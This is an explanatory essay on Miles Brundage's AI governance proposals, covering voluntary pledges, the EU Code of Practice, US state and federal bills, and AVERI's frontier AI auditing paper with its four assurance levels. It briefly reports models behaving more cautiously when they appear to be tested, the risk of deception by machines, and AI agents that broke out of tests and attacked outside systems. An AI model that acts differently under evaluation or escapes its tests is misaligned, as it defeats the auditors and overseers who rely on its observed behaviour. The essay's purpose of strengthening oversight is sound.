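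The record from 2019 supports his account of the motives, since it shows ordinary reasons to worry about misuse. Six months after the first release, OpenAI described research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's writing credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also said it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

It is harder to tell whether the caution was necessary. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 with Brundage and later co-founded Anthropic, has become warier of basing policy on imagined risks, because nobody can say when they will arrive or how bad they will be. Clark also says, in remarks quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that governments seldom give power back. These are good reasons to avoid hasty laws, but weaker reasons for a company not to take a few extra months over a release.

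Other critics have focused on OpenAI's lobbying. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, recounts that chief executive Sam Altman proposed licensing for AI developers to the US Senate in May 2023 and later backed away from the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that some of its researchers publicly supported and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to align its rules with national and global standards and warned that 1,000 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #14*, called the letter "deeply bad faith".

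OpenAI also served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, wrote in an online thread quoted by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation.

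By 9 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief was asking for regulation again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. OpenAI can fairly reply that it also wanted national rules in 2025. Still, a rival or regulator who had relied on its position at any point since 2023 would have had to revise their plans at least once. This is the difficulty with commitments that Brundage described.

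### Missing safety reports

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a model's risks from its developer's published report, and in 2025 some of these reports came late or not at all. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Critics said this broke pledges Google had made in 2023, and in August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. A month earlier, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) had contrasted the missing report with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Brundage did not make these criticisms, but they fit his diagnosis, since a company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine and reaches the market sooner.

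### Standards, incentives and evidence

Brundage set out his remedy on 19 June 2025 in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. By standards he means a detailed, agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. Food regulators limit contaminants and aviation regulators prescribe tests for aircraft, but AI has nothing so well established. He wants the standards to be exact where possible, flexible elsewhere, and updated by experts. He does not insist on formal technical standards, some of which are paywalled and little read.

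Brundage would like Congress to fine companies that violate a specific set of standards and to encourage them to report their mistakes honestly. He prefers this to a patchwork of state laws, and to leaving the EU to make rules for American companies. But he accepts that others may prefer rewards to fines, or pressure from the private sector to pressure from government. Governments and businesses could refuse to buy from developers that fall short, and governments could attach conditions to imports of restricted chips. Insurers could charge careful companies less, though he admits that insurance against cyberattacks has not clearly succeeded. Investors could examine a company's safety before making it a large loan, and consumers could consult independent ratings. He wants to use several of these incentives at once, because a company that isn't deterred by insurance premiums may still fear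 a lawsuit, and because an industry finds it harder to capture many judges than one.

Evidence is whatever lets a sceptic believe that a company follows the standards. A company can publish some of it, such as its score on a safety benchmark that others can rerun. When the evidence includes secrets, an independent assessor can instead test the public product or audit internal documents. Employees can also report violations that the company hides.

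Brundage argues that strong protection for whistleblowers makes even silence informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious violation. If an employee would report it only one time in ten, and nobody makes false reports, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 18%. If good protection raises reporting to eight times in ten, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 5%.

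Removing any one of the three parts makes the other two much weaker. Google's 2023 pledges were standards of a sort, but there was no penalty for breaking them. A law that fined companies for "unsafe" AI without defining it would mostly create legal work. Fines for breaking a clear rule deter few people if most violations go undetected, as in the example where inspectors catch one offender in ten. A company could also publish hundreds of test results without readers being able to tell whether it had passed.

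Brundage also describes a problem with evidence that he named after Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, from May 2025, he points out that testing a system proves little if the company may be showing testers the wrong one. He therefore wants outsiders to examine the company, including models it uses internally and never sells. Companies also change their policies more slowly than their products. By May 2025, Anthropic had publicly updated its main safety policy at most four times, while it had launched more systems than that and altered many of them repeatedly.

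Standards are the hardest part to supply, because a rule can require only what somebody knows how to do. Brundage says his framework leaves out technical solutions for safety, among other things.

### The European test case

Brundage's example is the EU's AI Act. Its incentives were fines set as a share of a company's income, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was to supply the standards. The requirements for evidence, including the role of outside assessors, were still in dispute when he wrote.

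Brundage had been commenting on the Code since its first draft. In *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), he and Ball broadly supported its disclosure rules but thought its list of "systemic risks" was far too long. They argued that companies can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, but not whether it will have "negative effects" on "society as a whole". The first company to release a new kind of model would have to treat such risks as real and take precautions. Later companies could skip those precautions because nothing had gone wrong, even though the first company's precautions might be the reason.

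Brundage and Ball proposed keeping five risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; and manipulation. They said drafters should add other risks only if they were extreme, with damage on the order of $10 billion. They also asked for clearer protection for employees who report violations to the authorities in good faith, and for one safety document instead of two.

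The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). On 15 January Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, "but that doesn't mean all is well". AI providers sent the drafters a joint list of objections, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a review of public documents from more than a dozen companies, gives Brundage's view on feasibility some independent support. It found precedents for measures in the draft's safety and security section, though a measure that one company already uses could still be expensive for others.

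The third draft, in March 2025, gave Brundage and Ball part of what they wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed its firmer rules on outside assessment but complained that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and apparently weakened whistleblower protections. The Commission released the final Code on 10 July, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Signatories must still write two documents, a general framework and a report on each model. In return, regulators presume that a company following the Code is obeying the law. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published by AI Frontiers, describes this as a powerful reason to sign. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing and Meta refused, according to the working-group page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2,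 3)*.

By late 2026 the EU had two of the three parts in reasonable shape. The Code supplied standards, and since August the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The third part, evidence, still lagged. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the duty to report serious incidents. Its main example is a hack that involved OpenAI's systems and hit Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The institute warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules in light of their purpose.

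### Vance's speech in Paris

Meanwhile, the American government was moving away from regulation. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

Brundage wrote *Emergency blog post* at the airport before flying home from a meeting on AI security in Paris. He welcomed Vance's call to protect AI technology and chips from theft, and hoped that security would attract both parties because it is less ideologically charged than safety. He thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, since Vance had said that safety could not be abandoned entirely. On jobs, Vance had promised that AI would be a tool for workers and not a replacement. Brundage, who had helped build a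 team on the subject, replied that nobody had a plan to achieve this.

Brundage shared some of Vance's suspicion of industry influence, but pointed out that company staff kept talking about catastrophe even though they had little to gain from it under this administration. An international scientific report, well protected from industry influence, had raised similar concerns.

That answers the charge that companies invented the danger, but not the charge that rules favour large companies. In August, Fortune (2026) published the argument that the staff, monitoring and committees needed to comply with California's safety law would form a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI had argued a year earlier that small companies should not carry burdens meant for large ones. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, though a new company with a very capable model would still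 have to pay for compliance.

Brundage's hopeful reading of Vance seemed generous at the time. A year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider their dismissal of AI safety.

### Dean Ball and private governance

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the European comment with Brundage, distrusts regulation more than Brundage does, and later led the writing of the White House's AI Action Plan. In March 2025 Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models.

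Ball told 80,000 Hours that although he was sceptical of regulation, he had concerns about where AI was heading, but his main fear, he said, was locking in poor rules. Private bodies can revise a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law, and developers can go to another body if one sets foolish requirements. The European Code gives this argument some support, because the EU began drafting its Act in 2021 with narrow systems in mind and had to add general-purpose AI partway through.

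In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage found Ball's proposal appealing and worth serious consideration in the political climate of the time. He commented on a shared copy of Ball's essay, Ball replied to some of the comments, and they published the exchange unfinished and without a conclusion. Brundage was not sure he endorsed everything he had written in it.

The proposal fits his later framework fairly well, with private bodies supplying the standards, certificates as evidence and legal protection as the incentive. The incentive is its weakest part, because a developer will join only if it expects lawsuits to cost more than certification. The Dispatch published an article objecting that the scheme therefore works only if liability stays unpleasant, which makes reforming liability counterproductive, and warning that governments would lose the habit of understanding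 AI for themselves. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agreed with Ball's general vision but doubted that it could cope with transformative AI or with a world where AI had become a matter of national security. Developers might also shop around for the most lenient certifier, so the government would need enough expertise to police the bodies it licensed.

### The demands for the end of 2025

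In "Time's Up for AI Policy", Brundage wrote that by the end of 2025 at the latest, the world needed comprehensive AI regulation in the United States, dramatic improvements in the government's expertise and in companies' safety culture, and significant progress in international talks on military AI.

The United States missed the deadline for regulation, and Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law by December 2026, but California and New York did more. Brundage helped review a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law of the kind the group had recommended. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after rewriting it to resemble SB 53. Having similar laws in two large states is better than the patchwork Brundage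 feared, but falls far short of the federal law he wanted.

Progress on government expertise is hard to judge. Brundage asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the office that enforces export controls, and his measure of progress was the number of AI engineers and scientists with security clearances. The institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and its tests of Chinese models in 2026 show that it can do serious technical work, but not how many cleared engineers and scientists the government employs.

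On safety culture, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), based on evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025, found that companies' commitment to safety lagged far behind their ambitions for capability. It also found that even the best companies lacked independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. But the missing reports of that summer support its findings, and "dramatic improvements" would have been hard to overlook.

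The closest thing to progress on military AI came after the deadline, when the US and China agreed in 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI in general. That falls well short of the rules Brundage had in mind.

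## How independent audits of AI companies would work

Outside testers usually examine an AI company's model shortly before its release. In May 2025 Brundage argued that they should examine the whole company. People in AI policy had already widened their focus from models to systems, meaning models together with their filters, tools and limits on use. He wanted them to go further and ask whether OpenAI or Anthropic, as organisations, would cause catastrophic risks.

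Part of his case rests on the Volkswagen problem and the slower pace at which company policies change. The rest concerns facts that tests of a model can't reveal. For example, whether a thief can steal the model depends on how quickly the company patches its software and whether employees can open work accounts on personal phones. Similarly, if a model receives many questions about flaws in one open-source code library, they may come from the library's maintainers fixing bugs or from a government agency collecting bugs for an attack. The questions could look much the same in both cases, so someone at the company has to investigate the accounts that sent them.

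In 2025 the best argument that a model was safe was often that it was too weak to do much harm. Brundage expected this argument to stop working soon. After that, safety would depend on safeguards, and on preventing anyone from stealing the model and removing them. He suggested that companies prepare "organizational safety cases", structured arguments covering their use of computing power, security and safety culture as well as their products.

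### AVERI and its paper

Brundage cofounded AVERI in 2025 to work on this problem and launched it on 15 January 2026. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". The launch post lists seven staff, including Brundage. AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to become a major auditor, though Brundage planned some pilot audits to show what is possible. Its staff work on standards, build tools and promote audits to governments, insurers and corporate buyers. One tool, BenchRisk, rates the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's internal tests without publishing them.

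*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper released at the launch, sets out the proposal. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, with deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper has 48 authors, who don't all endorse everything in it. It deals mainly with models whose weights stay private. This is a large gap for Brundage in particular, since he expects powerful AI to spread, and some of the strongest Chinese models are free to download.

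### What auditors would examine

Some details ought to stay secret even if AI companies publish more. A full description of bioweapons safeguards, for example, would help people get around them. Other details mean little to non-experts. Companies also choose which results to release. Financial auditors already deal with this problem by reading confidential accounts and publishing a conclusion investors can use.

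Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development.
- **Unintended behaviour**, from deleting somebody's files to escaping human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of model weights or customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

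They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it missed only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills by relying on AI.

An audit can be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. The paper calls this an "abstraction error" and treats such errors as the main reason to audit whole companies. Auditors may check the flagship product while a riskier model is running inside the company, or approve a system whose filters the company loosens the following week. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out a harmful plan when it runs as an agent with many tools. A company can also protect its public service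 well but leave its stored model weights exposed.

Because AI products change so often, an audit can go out of date within days. The paper recommends reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, its models when it trains or releases them, and its live services continuously with automated tools. A certificate would lapse if the facts behind it changed. To protect secrets, auditors could work on company premises or company laptops, with no single auditor seeing everything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that keeps both the model and the test questions private, but only on small systems.

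### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They do not measure safety, so an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's security was very poor. Auditors at higher levels see more information and take less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
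|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Possible already |
| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals; safety documents, incident records and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
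| **AAL-3**, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

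Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where even a very suspicious party has to be convinced.

The authors count a review by METR, which measures time horizons, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, including the method, test results and descriptions of safeguards. AAL-2 depended on standard methods and better ways to protect secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a rigorous audit still had no standard, so at least one of these conditions was late.

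### Checking a claim about stolen weights

If a company says its weights are protected from theft, auditors first have to ask which thieves it means. It might mean a well-funded criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service.

At AAL-1, the auditors would mostly test one model through its public interface, which reveals little about where the company stores the weights. They could read a security policy and ask key staff who is responsible for it. They might conclude that they found no obvious conflict between the claim and the documents. They probably wouldn't find out if the company didn't follow its own policy.

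At AAL-2, auditors could interview engineers, study past incidents and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. But they would still check only a sample. If the company keeps copies of the weights in 50 places, one of them badly protected, auditors who inspect ten at random have only a 20% chance of inspecting the badly protected one. The company might also have a copy that it didn't tell them about.

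AAL-3 auditors could inspect all 50 places and would have continuous records that should reveal a new copy. They would check every important security measure themselves. The remaining danger is that somebody has tampered with the records or the hardware. AAL-4 is meant to deal with that through separate teams, surprise visits, rewards for employees who report a theft, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

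Theft of model weights is a difficult case even for AAL-4, which is supposed to catch violations before they do significant harm. Brundage and colleagues note that somebody could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Detecting the theft an hour later may identify the thief, but it won't undo the copying. Auditors can therefore be very confident that a company's security works without being able to promise that nobody will steal the weights.

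### Who pays, and who lets the auditors in

If a company hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The paper cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. It recommends that payment not depend on the findings, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies.

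Some other industries use a benchmark of 10% or 15% for the share of an audit firm's fees that can safely come from one client. If every client paid the same fees, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. The authors suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other kinds of work.

Better still, someone other than the audited company could pay, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. The paper doesn't choose among these options, though it asks for progress by the end of 2026. The choice can't wait long, because AAL-3 requires someone other than the company to pay.

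Auditors would still depend on the company for access even if someone else paid them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new audit laws, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in" (CalMatters report in Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than a new source of fees would.

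Working inside a company could also make auditors reluctant to criticise it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies to verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Their objection also applies to Brundage's paper, which suggests embedded auditors as one way to monitor companies continuously and cites their use at nuclear plants and large banks.

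Chiodo and Edwards also distrust Anthropic's plan to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, even though Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. METR has already tried something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The public still wouldn't see the redacted material, but a company would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

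### Checkbox audits and too few auditors

Companies that know what auditors will check can prepare for those checks and neglect everything else, so Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American nonprofit that oversees financial auditors. An AI version would set standards, repeat some audits to check the results, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did bad work. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

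The PCAOB is a slightly discouraging model. Congress created it in the early 2000s, after Enron, but the paper says that financial audits had still turned into rubber stamps before the 2008 crisis. The authors acknowledge that conflicts of interest persisted after the reforms, and they want most of the new body's independence to come from diverse funding and a board with many members from outside AI and auditing. That may help, but it's hard to find people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to either industry.

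Good auditors are also scarce. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had about 15 to 20. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, or part of the work will go unchecked. The paper proposes training academics, accrediting auditors, and letting a lead auditor hire security firms or biologists for particular tasks. It also warns against creating demand too quickly, because auditors might respond by producing a lot of poor work. If a law required AAL-3 audits of every frontier company tomorrow, most of those audits would not meet the AAL-3 standard.

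Even skilled auditors may get misleading answers from the models. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The average effect was small, but models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employee. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that some older models mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Like Volkswagen's cars, models may behave differently when tested, though here the company may have done nothing wrong. Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it doesn't seem to detect a test. Steinhardt replies that samples of past use won't reveal new problems before they happen. The paper predicts that auditors will eventually have to rule out deception by machines, but it offers research plans more than a solution.

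### Findings that change nothing

Miranda Bogen, founder of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, previously worked on responsible AI at Meta. She asks what happens after evaluators find a problem, and says testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

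Brundage agrees with much of this. In his framework, audits supply the evidence, while standards and incentives have to come from elsewhere. Two of the incentives he had already suggested were government purchasing and insurance. His paper proposes tying both to audits and adds that lawmakers could require audits directly. If a company refused, without a good reason, to show the auditor something, the auditor would assume the worst and report accordingly.

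But none of these directly controls whether a company releases a model. The paper does not propose that an auditor should be able to stop a release, and in his launch post Brundage wrote that requiring government approval before deployment would rarely if ever be right for AI. A company could therefore release a model the day after a damning audit, if it was willing to lose some customers and pay more for insurance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the danger. Lost sales may be enough to make a company fix an unreliable product, but they are a weak response to a model that could help start a pandemic.

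The standards are also weak. According to the paper, existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but specify little about their content. An auditor might then certify that a company had faithfully followed a bad policy. In April 2026, Brundage was still discussing the weaknesses of the California and New York laws on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

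Bogen also co-wrote a September paper that warns of capture and "regulatory moats" around large companies. It notes that the industry's proposals focus on catastrophe and may miss harm to civil rights. Brundage's list is wider than most, since it includes emotional dependence and self-harm, but it does not name discrimination as a category. On moats, his paper concedes that small startups might give up on launching products if they can't manage even a basic audit.

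### Audits in law and company practice

California has gone furthest in the United States towards setting up independent AI audits. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. These laws deal with the supply of auditors, and Newsom asked a group of experts to advise whether the state should also require companies to admit them.

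The state responded on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the new report recommends compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown, which goes well beyond the paper's proposals and partly answers Bogen's question. Eight days later, Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026) reported that the governor wanted quick action on bills that would grant these powers. The measures were still proposals at the start of December.

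Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would also replace differing state rules with national ones, which OpenAI has long wanted. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits.

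The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless they can't find qualified evaluators. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a company might be able to claim this exception after little searching. More auditors would make the exception harder to claim, which would strengthen the rule without any change to its text.

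Lost Coast Outpost reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside systems in 2026. These commitments are still voluntary.

### How much of this is Brundage's doing

AVERI staff helped draft AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that AVERI helped found. AEF-1 covers topics including conflicts of interest, access and limits on publication. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on the forum's website calling for standards for independent evaluators.

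Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on California's report, is also an adviser to AVERI. But she specializes in designing AI regulation and had her own reasons to support outside oversight, so her role doesn't show that California took its ideas from Brundage. The only evidence that he influenced the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposal is that they resemble what he wanted. Brundage and others have called for AI testing for most of a decade, and the security incidents of 2026 gave politicians a more obvious reason to act than a paper did.

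Brundage now leads an organisation that aims to make audits universal, and some of his allies could profit if it succeeds. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that evaluate AI. The AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI and employs two of the authors, has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Because they have an interest in selling audits, their admissions are more credible than their promises, especially that nobody could yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels.
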